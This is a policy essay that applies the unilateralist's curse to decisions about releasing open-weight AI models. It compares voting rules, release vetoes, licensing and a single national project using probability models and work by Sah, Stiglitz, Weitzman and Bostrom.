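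His answer suggests that other people's restraint is weak evidence about the value of acting if they are afraid or lack the information to judge. In the formal model, deciders hold back because they have assessed the initiative and think it harmful, so four refusals give the fifth decider good reason to doubt a favourable estimate. The senators, however, had not studied the documents, and Ellsberg wrote that Fulbright held back for fear of reprisals from the executive.

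Ellsberg did not make the decision to publish alone either. He gave most of the study to the *New York Times*, whose reporter Neil Sheehan had lied to him, according to The Intercept (2023). The newspaper then decided for itself to publish. When a court stopped it after three instalments, Ellsberg gave copies to other newspapers, and eventually supplied nineteen in all. Editors who could read the documents also thought they were worth publishing, although newspapers competing for a story are not neutral judges.

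Ellsberg was also selective. He withheld four volumes about secret peace negotiations, which he accepted were especially sensitive, according to University of Texas Press, their later publisher. Prados (2011), in *National Archives (NARA) Releases Pentagon Papers!*, reports that researchers compared the volumes he did leak with the government's claims of danger and found those claims very weak, even by the standards of 1971.

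### Memory and luck

Unilateral action may seem to have gone well only because people remember the successes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may have been rarer than failures but more extreme. Hornbein said he found his examples by "a cursory glance through history", a method that tends to turn up famous successes.

But rare, extreme successes could outweigh many failures. If nine unilateral acts each did 1 unit of harm and a tenth did 20 units of good, the net gain would be 11 units, and a rule preventing all ten would have been a mistake. Memory can also be biased in the other direction, because a good idea that someone abandoned under pressure may have left no trace. A fair test would need a list of unilateral acts chosen without regard to how they turned out, and neither Hornbein nor Bostrom and colleagues offer one.

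In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that past unilateralists may have been lucky, like a gambler who bets unwisely and still wins. Luck would normally run out over centuries of bets, unless their outcomes were linked. Suppose each of 100 unilateral acts had a 40% chance of turning out well. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that more than half would turn out well would be less than 2%. If they all depended on a single fact, such as whether science is good for humanity on the whole, that chance would be 40%. Bostrom and colleagues thought history might amount to a single long bet on science and innovation.

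Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), developed this idea by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck rather than care. His main example is the atomic bomb, which turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, governments could not have kept the weapon from people who wanted to destroy cities.

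In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that luck is very hard to prove and that invention is not a random draw. Engineers build on existing technologies step by step, so experts may be able to predict where the dangers lie. Better forecasting would reduce the role of luck in future, but it does not show that past inventors knew what they were avoiding. A reader of Hornbein's essay suggested that the curse may be "good until it suddenly isn't". The possibility of luck does not prove that those inventors were wrong to act, but it makes a long run of good results weaker evidence than it appears, especially about technologies unlike any before them.

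### Does the curse offset too much obedience?

The curse may have done good in the past. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that scholars in earlier centuries deferred far too much to authority, so a tendency to act alone may have brought them closer to the right balance between deference and independence.

The formal model shows how this could work. Suppose five deciders face equal numbers of good initiatives, worth +1, and harmful ones, worth −1. Because they fear disapproval, each acts only when their estimate of an initiative's value exceeds zero by some margin. The table gives the results for different margins, with the same normally distributed errors as before.

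| Margin | Good initiative goes ahead | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 57.8% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 96.9% | 10.9% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 57.8% | 0.7% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10.9% | 0.02% | 0.05 |

A margin of 1 doubles the average result to 0.43, which is close to the best possible. A group that is already this cautious doesn't need the principle of conformity, and if its members added another 1 to guard against the curse, their average result would fall to 0.29. A group that started with a margin of 2 and added another 1 would do much worse than one with no caution. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged this danger in 2013, comparing it to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other.

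The strength of this reply therefore depends on how much pressure to conform remains. Bostrom and colleagues think there may now be little or none in science, where people win prizes for being original and first. Hornbein thinks such pressure will last as long as human nature does. The pressure probably varies by field. AI companies can gain publicity by publishing weights, and the public criticism they face is much weaker than the pressure the Church put on Galileo. An existing bias towards obedience is therefore a weak reason not to correct for the curse in their case.

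### Conflicts of values

Some famous dissenters do not fit the theory, because they and their opponents had different goals. A commenter on Hornbein's essay argued that this was true of Galileo and Ellsberg, since the Church had different values from Galileo's modern admirers, and many officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues had already questioned whether everyone in Galileo's case cared only about the common good. They also doubted that many other people could have done what he did.

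Schindler and Tubman are clearer examples. The principle of conformity applies to well-meaning people who disagree about the value of an action. The Nazis and the slaveholders did not share the rescuers' aims, so the principle did not require Schindler or Tubman to defer to them, and the rescues do not count against it.

Semmelweis's case is harder to dismiss, because the doctors who rejected his methods also wanted their patients to live. Petrov probably shared his superiors' wish to avoid an accidental nuclear war. But he helped prevent an irreversible step, so his example gives little support to people who want to take one.

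Limiting the principle to people with shared goals also makes it harder to apply, since a group may be wrong about its own motives. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of mafia bosses running a cartel that any one of them could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses do not defer to one another, yet they may sincerely believe the cartel serves the common good. Similarly, officials who have done wrong may say that a whistleblower should respect the group's judgment. Delmas (2015) regards government leaks as wrong on the face of it but notes that they often expose serious wrongdoing, as the Pentagon Papers did.

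### Armstrong's three conditions

Armstrong offered a different reply, arguing that over-optimism so often does good because many institutions rely on it and correct it later, as in his example of the malaria drug. Markets work similarly. Most new businesses that the majority thinks worthless probably are, so the curse is a fair warning to entrepreneurs. Society still benefits when they try, because customers reject the bad ideas and everyone gains from the few good ones.

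The three areas that worried Armstrong lack this protection.

- **Tail risks** are small chances of extreme harm. His example was research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists defended it with the usual internal reviews and with reviewers who had similar priorities, although nobody had designed these checks for a possible pandemic. Because such disasters are rare, people have to rely on theoretical models instead of experience. Their estimates then differ widely, which makes the curse worse.
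- **Under-regulated areas** lack effective outside control. When companies added lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had no good way to detect and limit the pollution.
- **New technologies** seldom have good rules in advance. This matters less if the manufacturer or a regulator can quickly correct any problem.

In 2016 Armstrong wrote that "future—not current" AI would meet all three conditions. As of 2026, the first clearly holds for the most capable models. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. This does not show that anyone could use the model to make a weapon, but people could still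 reach very different estimates of a potentially very large harm.

The second condition still holds in part. Government bodies tested Kimi K3, but Moonshot decided whether to publish it. Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which says that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Standards bodies have recommended measures such as clearer rules on disclosing risks.

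AI models are no longer new in the ordinary sense, so the third condition now depends more on whether anyone can correct a mistake. A company that offers hosted access can fix a fault for all its users at once. Tse and colleagues note that when the weights are public, a fix works only for people who choose to install it. Armstrong's reason for caution about new technologies therefore applies much more strongly to open weights than to hosted access.

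Caution can also do harm, even when all three conditions hold. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled what happens when a developer withholds an AI model and others look for substitutes. Under the baseline assumptions, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so withholding would delay defenders more. But immediate release would also help less skilled attackers who had no other source, and lasting harm from copies that nobody can recall could outweigh the benefit to defenders. Commey found that each of four release policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted open weights, was best under some assumptions.

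The historical objection is a good reason to reject a general habit of conformity, but it applies much less to irreversible steps that could cause extreme harm. If Galileo or Semmelweis had been wrong, other astronomers could have refuted the theory and hospitals could have stopped the handwashing. The irreversible acts in the record have turned out less well, including Austin's release of rabbits and the bomb project that Rotblat came to doubt. Ellsberg's leak was irreversible and is now widely admired, but even he withheld the volumes he considered most sensitive.

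## Which decision rule makes the fewest costly mistakes?

The curse is a flaw in the rule that any one decider may act alone. If five equally able deciders voted on each release, a simple majority would approve few bad releases and block few good ones. Requiring a larger majority would work even better if the harm from a bad release far exceeded the benefit from a good one. Letting one of the five decide would also remove the curse, but with worse results than a simple majority.

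### The tallest decides

Bostrom and colleagues use a deliberately arbitrary norm to show that a simple rule can remove the curse. The tallest person able to act goes ahead if they think the initiative is worthwhile, and everyone else holds back. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so the tallest person is as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it, and the group has no bias towards acting. But nothing corrects that person's own errors and biases, and Bostrom and colleagues thought people were very unlikely to accept the norm.

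Letting the tallest person decide ignores the other four people's estimates, which are just as accurate. Any other way of picking a single decider has the same weakness, unless it picks someone with better judgment. The table compares the tallest-person norm ("one decider") with other rules for five deciders whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The last column assumes that half the candidates for release are worth +1 and half −1, so a group that never made a mistake would average 0.50.

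| Decision rule | Harmful release goes ahead (V* = −1) | Good release goes ahead (V* = +1) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| One decider | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.34 |
| Majority (three of five) | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.47 |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 81.9% | 0.41 |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.21 |
| Pooled average above zero | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.49 |

A majority wrongly approves a harmful release only if at least three of the five people are wrong. There are ten ways to pick three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.159³ × 0.841², or 2.8%. Adding the small chances that four or five are wrong gives 3.1%. A lone decider would match this majority only if the standard deviation of their errors were 0.54 instead of 1, making them almost twice as accurate as the others.

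Unanimity has the same average as letting any one act, because it is the curse in reverse and loses 57.8% of the good releases.

Acting on the average of all five estimates gives the best result, since it also uses the strength of each person's opinion. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues note that in the formal model the average is the group's best joint estimate. This works only if people report their estimates honestly. If four deciders put the value of a release at −1 and a fifth, who badly wants it, reports +5, the average is +0.2 and the release goes ahead. In a vote, the fifth person can add only one approval. Bostrom and colleagues liked majority voting partly because it follows the middle estimate, so one extreme opinion has little effect. Voting also reduces biases that the voters don't all share.

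Even with a single decision point, the release authority could be a panel that votes rather than one person. The table suggests that it should be a panel unless one person's judgment is much better than everyone else's.

### When a bad release costs far more

The averages in the table are calculated as if a harmful release were no worse than the loss of a good one. For a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, the harm could be much larger than the benefit of an ordinary good release. Suppose half the candidates are still bad, but each bad release does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good. Each decider's chance of misjudging a candidate stays at 15.9%. The next table gives the gains and losses per candidate, measured in units of the benefit from one good release.

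| Decision rule | Gain from good releases | Loss from bad releases | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 0.50 | 28.92 | −28.42 |
| One decider | 0.42 | 7.93 | −7.51 |
| Majority | 0.48 | 1.55 | −1.07 |
| Pooled average above zero | 0.49 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 0.21 | 0.01 | +0.21 |
| Four of five | 0.41 | 0.14 | +0.27 |

For example, out of 200 candidates, four-of-five approval lets through 82 of the 100 good ones and an average of 0.28 of the 100 bad ones, which do 28 units of harm. The net gain is 54 units, or 0.27 per candidate. Unanimity comes second because it would prevent nearly all of that harm but give up another 40 good releases. A majority lets through about three bad releases, but these do 310 units of harm, far more than the 97 good releases gain. A lone decider lets through 16 bad releases, which is much worse than releasing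 nothing.

Keeping the chances of misjudgment fixed is a simplification, because in the formal model nobody would ever approve a release that was truly 100 standard deviations bad. Fixed chances are more realistic when the harm depends on something that tests cannot show well, such as whether any of a model's millions of users will try to build a biological weapon. If greater harm were easier to see, a looser rule could be best. For example, if each decider missed only 2.3% of the bad releases instead of 15.9%, a majority would be the best of the voting rules even at these stakes, with a net result of +0.48.

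It is also unrealistic to assume that people would keep approving anything they judged slightly better than nothing when a mistake could cost so much. If each decider could demand a more favourable estimate before approving, and everyone chose the best threshold for the rule in force, the results would be closer together:

- a pooled average would gain 0.42 per candidate
- a majority and four-of-five approval would each gain 0.32
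- unanimity would gain 0.26
- the rule that any one may act would gain 0.09
- one decider would gain 0.02.

Five cautious developers who could each act alone would therefore do slightly better than one equally cautious decider. To avoid disasters, the lone decider has to be so strict that it also rejects most good releases.

All these figures also assume that the panel members' errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, four-of-five approval with the original thresholds would let through 4.7% of the bad releases instead of 0.3%. At these stakes, even requiring unanimity would then be worse than never releasing anything. A panel whose members all rely on the same benchmarks gives much less protection than its size suggests.

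### How large should the majority be?

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this problem for companies choosing investment projects. They argued that people will always accept some bad projects and reject some good ones, and that how an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how those errors add up. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit accepts it. In a *hierarchy*, every level must approve it. Developers who can each publish similar model weights form a polyarchy, and a chain of reviewers who can each stop a release forms a hierarchy.

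Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which all n members judge a project and it goes ahead if at least k of them approve. They showed that the best k depends on how accurate the members are and on a single number that describes the candidates:

β = (share of bad candidates × loss from a bad one) / (share of good candidates × gain from a good one)

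The example above has equal shares of good and bad candidates and a loss of 100, so β is 100. If only one candidate in fifty were bad, β would be about 2. A committee should therefore require more agreement when bad candidates would do more harm or when more of the candidates are bad.

Each vote is evidence about whether a release is good. A decider approves 84.1% of good releases and 15.9% of bad ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that a release is good by 84.1/15.9, or about 5.3, and each refusal divides them by the same amount. If half the candidates are good, the odds start at 1 to 1. Three approvals and two refusals raise them to 5.3 to 1, four approvals and one refusal to 149 to 1, and five approvals to about 4,200 to 1. A release is worthwhile only if these odds exceed the ratio of the loss from a bad release to the gain from a good one. If that ratio is 100, at least four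 of the five deciders must approve.

A majority is therefore the best rule for these five deciders if a bad release does up to 5.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. Four-of-five approval is best from 5.3 to 149 times, and unanimity from 149 to about 4,200 times. Above that, the group should release nothing, even if all five approve. Sah and Stiglitz leave out this last case because they assume that an organisation can make a profit under at least one rule.

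The rule that any one may act can also be right, but only if missing a good candidate is at least 149 times as bad as accepting a bad one. Some business ideas may come close to this ratio, since a failed company loses its investors' money and a very successful one can benefit millions of people. Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that the better the candidates are, the better polyarchies do relative to committees.

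A larger group needs a smaller proportion of votes for approval. With the same accuracy and a ratio of 100, the best rule is four votes out of five, six out of nine or twelve out of twenty-one. In each case, approvals must outnumber refusals by three. Sah and Stiglitz proved that when the two kinds of error are equally likely, as they are here, the best rule gets closer to a simple majority as the group grows. A fixed requirement such as 80% would make a large group needlessly strict if its members judge independently.

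Adding deciders also adds work. Every member of a committee evaluates every candidate, while a hierarchy stops at the first refusal. Five reviewers working in sequence, any of whom could refuse, would carry out an average of 2.4 evaluations per candidate instead of five. But reviewing in sequence takes longer, because each reviewer waits for the one before. The delay matters less for a model that would do harm, but it postpones the benefits of a good one.

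Relying on a lone decider also makes the quality of decisions depend on who holds the post. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, modelled how managers choose other managers and found that their quality varies more over time in centralised systems. A very able person at the top does a lot of good, but a company or government that relies on one person must also expect some bad periods. Any bad decisions to release open weights during those periods could not be reversed.

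### Can strategic voting undermine unanimity?

So far, each decider has voted according to their own judgment. Deciders who think about how their vote affects the outcome may vote differently, which can make unanimity much less safe than it looks.

In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that requiring more votes to convict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. Requiring more votes seems natural because many people regard convicting the innocent as worse than acquitting the guilty. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the same problem, explains that this protection may be an illusion. Under unanimity, the risk of convicting an innocent person never falls to zero, however large the jury is.

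The same reasoning applies when five deciders must all agree to a release and one of them judges it harmful. Her vote matters only if the other four approve, because otherwise the release fails anyway. If those four have judged for themselves, their approvals put the odds that the release is good at about 790 to 1, and her own doubts reduce the odds only to 149 to 1. If a bad release does no more harm than a good one does good, she should approve it against her own judgment. But the others can reason the same way, and once they do, their approvals are weaker evidence.

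When the stakes are equal, the five reach an equilibrium in which each person with an unfavourable judgment still approves 54% of the time. A harmful release then goes ahead 8.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% if everyone votes on their own judgment and 3.1% under a majority. The 8.5% rises towards 13% as more deciders are added.

The problem is much smaller when the stakes justify a strict rule. If a bad release does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, a doubter votes for release only about 2% of the time, and a harmful release goes ahead in about 0.02% of cases. If release requires four of five votes at the same stakes, nobody has a reason to vote against their own judgment. A doubter's vote then matters only when the others have split three to one, and her own judgment should settle such a close case. Matching the required majority to the stakes therefore also encourages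 honest voting.

Sah and Stiglitz avoided this difficulty by assuming that every member's vote depends on what that member has learned. They argued that an organisation would do better without a member who approved or refused everything. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that sensible people may partly ignore their own evidence even when they all want the right outcome.

Experiments support part of their theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion first. When conviction had to be unanimous, many participants voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence. But the groups' final decisions fit the theory less well than the individual votes did. Members of a release panel would normally share their test results before voting, and a doubter who can explain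 her reasons has less need to guess what the others know.

Unanimity is also weak evidence if someone may have pressured the whole panel. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues that this made sense if a powerful person might have captured the court, because captured judges all vote the same way, while a single dissent suggests the judges were free to disagree.

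Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone who wants a release has captured all five deciders, so that they approve it whatever the evidence. Five approvals then leave odds of only about 42 to 1 that the release is good, instead of 4,200 to 1, while four approvals and one refusal still leave odds of 149 to 1. At stakes of 100 to 1, the panel's net result under four-of-five approval would fall from +0.27 to −0.23. Few governments would block a release on the grounds that all their experts approved it. Someone who knew that unanimous approval would block a release might also arrange one false dissent, although Dewan expects this to be harder than forcing a unanimous verdict. The example still shows that a strict voting rule gives little protection if one company or government can influence every voter.

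### When interests differ

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone wants the same outcome and that people disagree only because they make mistakes. The economist Martin Weitzman studied the opposite case in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), where countries can cool the planet with reflective particles but want different amounts of cooling because climate change affects them differently. Bangladesh might want a lot because of rising seas, while other countries fear changes to their weather. If each country can act alone, the one that wants the most cooling decides for the world. Weitzman calls it the dominant "free driver", and every other country gets more cooling than it wants.

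In Weitzman's model, each person loses λ for every unit of cooling above the amount they prefer and 1 − λ for every unit below it. Suppose that a share s of the population wants more. One extra unit saves each of those people 1 − λ and costs everyone else λ, so the total gain is

s(1 − λ) − (1 − s)λ = s − λ

The extra unit is worthwhile only if s is greater than λ, so increasing cooling should require a share λ of the votes. If too much cooling is as bad as too little, λ is one half and a simple majority is enough. Weitzman suggested, somewhat arbitrarily, that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, which makes λ three quarters. He proposed a world assembly in which each country's votes might be proportional to its population. Increasing cooling would require three quarters of the votes, while one quarter would be enough to reduce it.

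At a ratio of 100 to 1, Weitzman's formula requires 99% of the votes, however many people vote, while Sah and Stiglitz's method requires only 12 votes out of 21. They differ because Sah and Stiglitz treat each vote as evidence about the same question, so more votes make the answer more certain. In Weitzman's model, each vote reflects one person's own gain or loss, and other people's votes don't reduce that loss.

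Disputes about AI releases involve both factual disagreements and conflicts of interest. Whether a model will help attackers more than defenders is a question of fact, and the votes of informed people are evidence about the answer. But a dispute over whether a release would help China at America's expense is partly a conflict of interest, and more votes cannot show which country's interest should come first. A rule designed to limit honest errors will be too lenient if voters who gain from a release can impose large losses on others.

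Weitzman's proposal also depends on being able to reduce cooling later if a quarter of the votes favour doing so. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a similar assembly for AI could vote to release a model but not to reverse the release. Weitzman called his proposal naive and had no good answer to why countries would agree to be outvoted. He thought agreement might still be easier than for cutting carbon emissions, because countries would not first have to settle who pays. Withholding weights does have disadvantages, mainly for the developers that wanted to publish them and the people who would have used the model.

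### Who should vote?

The choice of voters can matter as much as the number of votes required. Bostrom and colleagues begin with the people who can undertake the initiative, mainly because they are often easy to identify. For a release, these would be the developers with similarly capable models.

Such a vote may leave out many of the people who think the initiative is harmful, because that belief may have led some of them not to develop the ability to undertake it. Suppose ten companies consider building a model whose release has a true value of −1, and only those that judge release worthwhile build it. If the builders later vote on the same judgments, every vote will be in favour. The harmful release will therefore go ahead if even one company built the model. The probability of that is 82.2%, the same as if any one company could release the model alone. AI is less exposed to this problem,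 because companies that refuse to publish weights still build powerful models and sell hosted access. But those companies would have a commercial reason to vote against release, because it would let a competitor give away a rival product.

Another possibility is to let everyone affected vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour an initiative that would affect millions of people, nearly all of whom think it harmful. A vote among the three would approve it, which seems wrong. A wider vote can also favour acting when a narrower one would not. They suggest that Ellsberg, who would have lost a vote among his colleagues, might have won one that included the American public.

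However, outsiders may lack the information they need to decide. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of experts who know how to make HIV spread through the air. The public can't judge whether to publish the method without learning what it is, and once they have learned it, a vote is pointless. The experts could instead imagine how other people would vote if they knew. Lack of information is less of a problem for AI models, because evaluators can describe what a model does without publishing its weights, as AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3.

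A third option is to give votes only to people who can judge the initiative competently. Under the jury theorem, a majority can do well even if some voters are poor judges, as long as voters are right more than half the time on average. But a group of weaker judges may need to be very large. If each voter were right 60% of the time, it would take about 85 independent voters to match the five deciders in the first table, and voters who rely on the same news reports are not independent. Expertise does not settle conflicts of interest. A panel of security researchers could estimate how many attacks a release would cause, but people who would suffer from those attacks could fairly want a say in how much risk is acceptable. To combine these options, representatives of the public could decide how serious a risk must be to stop a release, and experts could vote on whether a particular model exceeds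 that limit.

Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether to count the vote of somebody who will not accept the result, but they leave the question open. In their example, five countries can undertake a geoengineering project. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Counting its vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others without giving up its own freedom. Excluding it might also encourage countries to accept the result in future.

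Excluding the fifth party gives a better result if it would vote for release regardless of the evidence. At stakes of 100 to 1, one such vote turns four-of-five approval into three-of-four approval among the honest voters, and the net result falls from +0.27 to −0.26. Excluding the fifth party and requiring the other four to agree gives +0.22. If the fifth party would have voted honestly, excluding it lowers the net result by only 0.05 per candidate, so wrongly excluding it does less harm than wrongly including it. The other four can still ask for its test results and consider them. An excluded developer can still publish its own weights, so these figures apply only to releases by developers that accept the outcome of the vote.

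## What is the case for one authority over releases?

The case for one authority is that a single developer can make an irreversible mistake that affects everyone, so an authority needs the power to refuse releases. The unilateralist's curse supports this power if a bad release would do several times as much harm as a good release would do good. The curse gives little support for deciding who may build advanced AI or for handing all development to one project, two stronger proposals that often accompany this one.

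### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some possible release of an AI model would do grave harm, and nobody could reverse it.
2. Several developers can make such a release.
3. Voluntary restraint fails if even one of them abstains from it.
4. The developer most likely to abstain is the one that sees the least danger.
5. Therefore, every release should need approval from a body that can refuse.

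Premise 1 is about what could happen, so it can be true even if every release so far has been harmless. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build a model that could, or do either after modification. Barnett warns that governments may lose the option of restraining AI later if the rules permit the release of any such model. As for premise 2, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, put the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, though not all would consider publishing weights.

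Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts premise 3 most bluntly, writing that even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Restraint also sets back the company that practises it. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which Amodei called a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

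Premise 4, which comes from the curse, also covers a company that breaks ranks in good faith, although "defection" suggests one that does so knowingly. Suppose five developers could each publish a model with a true value of −1, and four promise not to. If the fifth is no more optimistic than the others, it wrongly publishes 15.9% of the time. But if it refused to promise because it saw the least danger in the model, it publishes 57.8% of the time, which is as often as at least one of the five would publish if none had promised.

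Appeals to conscience would not stop such a developer, because it believes publishing is right. The threat of lawsuits would not deter it much, since a developer that expects no harm expects to pay no damages. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) and agrees.

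The conclusion also depends on unstated assumptions. The body must judge releases at least as well as a typical developer, and its refusals must bind everyone who could publish. Even a competent body that everyone obeyed would block some good releases by mistake, so the harm it prevents must outweigh that loss.

### Must attackers have the advantage?

The argument for a release authority requires only that some releases would be harmful and that developers cannot always tell which. It does not require attackers to have a general advantage, so someone can accept it and still agree with the companies that signed the July letter on open weights, which argued that open models help defenders.

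Suppose developers consider 100 releases, of which 90 are good (V* = +1) and 10 are harmful (V* = −1). Publishing all 100 would make the world better off by 80, so openness helps on the whole. Publishing only the good ones would make it better off by 90. An authority decides on each release separately, so even if defenders gain on average, that doesn't settle whether it should allow a particular release.

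Out of ninety good models and ten harmful ones, five developers who can each act alone would release nearly all the good ones and an average of 5.8 harmful ones. A single authority as accurate as each developer would release only 1.6 harmful models on average, but it would hold back 14.3 good ones. The authority would therefore prevent about four harmful releases and about fourteen good ones.

If a harmful release did only as much harm as a good one did good, a single authority would reduce the net benefit from 84 to 74. The authority is worthwhile only if a harmful release does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a good one does good, which is why premise 1 has to specify grave harm. Like the earlier high-stakes examples, the figure of 3.4 depends on the assumption that greater harm is no easier to recognise in advance.

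An advantage for defenders changes how many candidates are harmful and how much damage each one does. The table shows the effect of changing the number of harmful candidates. Its last column gives the smallest harm-to-benefit ratio at which one decider does better than five developers who are each free to release.

| Harmful candidates in 100 | Harmful releases, five free developers | Harmful releases, one decider | Good releases held back by one decider | Harm ratio needed |
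|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 15.7 | 37 |

If defenders could fix software flaws quickly, fewer models would be harmful on balance, so a single authority would be justified only if each harmful release did even more harm relative to the good an ordinary release does. Quick fixes would also limit the damage from each harmful release, making that condition harder to meet. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could do far more than 37 times as much harm as an ordinary release does good, but one that helped criminals rob more companies for a few months might not. The case for an authority is therefore stronger for biological risks than for most hacking tools, and the authority could set different limits for each.

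An authority can also reduce the losses from its mistakes. If five people voted by majority, they would hold back about three good releases instead of fourteen, and would do better than developers deciding for themselves even if the harm and benefit were equal. A refusal need not be final, because the developer can offer hosted access or improve the model and apply again. If a wrongly refused release lost only a quarter of its value, the fourteen refusals would lose 3.6 units of benefit, less than the 4.2 units of harm that even a lone decider would prevent.

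Exempting weaker models would further reduce the number of good releases held back. If sixty of the ninety good candidates and none of the harmful ones were exempt, a lone decider would hold back fewer than five good releases. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or deter deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

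Rules that apply only to companies above a certain size are riskier than rules that apply to any model above a certain capability. Under the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious developer able to release a dangerous model decides whether it gets released, and that developer may be too small for size-based rules to cover.

### Veto, licensing or a single project

Three arrangements could count as central control of AI, and the unilateralist's curse supports at most the first. Under a *veto*, many developers build their own models, but one body can stop any of them from releasing a model. Under *licensing*, the government decides which developers may build advanced models. In a *single project*, one organisation builds everything.

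The curse arises because each developer is free to release a dangerous model alone. A veto removes only that freedom, so developers can still compete, sell hosted access and publish models the authority approves.

Licensing reduces the number of developers, but each remaining developer still decides alone whether to release a model. If licensing cut their number from five to two, they would still release an average of 2.9 of the ten harmful models in the example, compared with 1.6 under a single decider. Licensing may have other merits, such as excluding careless companies, but these don't depend on the curse, because they would matter just as much if only one company could build AI. If training a model is itself irreversible and dangerous, the curse applies to training too. In that case it supports a veto over the training run, but it still doesn't show who should have a licence.

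A single project would reduce the number of deciders to one, but it would lose the check of having a developer and a separate authority both judge a model. Under a veto, a harmful model is released only if some developer wants to release it and the authority wrongly agrees. With five developers and independent errors, the chance is 57.8% × 15.9%, or 9.2%. A single project that judged its own models would release a harmful one 15.9% of the time, or 30.9% if it counted a gain of 0.5 for itself, as in the earlier example of self-interest.

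A national project might not remain the only one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this recommendation as an example of a growing belief that the United States is already in a race, and argues that racing could allow a rival to overtake America, start a war or cause humanity to lose control of AI. The commission wanted its programme to win the race rather than to prevent harmful releases. If China answered with its own project, there would again be two deciders, each able to release its models without the other's consent.

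### The vulnerable-world argument

Some people want much more than a veto because they doubt that dangerous abilities will stay with a few developers. Bostrom gave the best argument for this view in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He hypothesised that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he called the *semi-anarchic default condition*.

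This condition has three features. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Countries cannot reliably solve their most serious problems of cooperation. And people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. If ten million people could use a tool capable of this, and only one in a million wanted to, ten people would try. A veto over releases would not stop them if they could make the tool themselves.

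Bostrom considered four responses: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, much stronger preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thought the first two had limited promise as general solutions and gave more attention to policing and governance. His extreme example of policing was a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He did not recommend building this system, and he accepted that such powers could be dangerous, for example in the hands of a tyrant. He treated the hypothesis as one reason to want such powers, which other reasons may outweigh.

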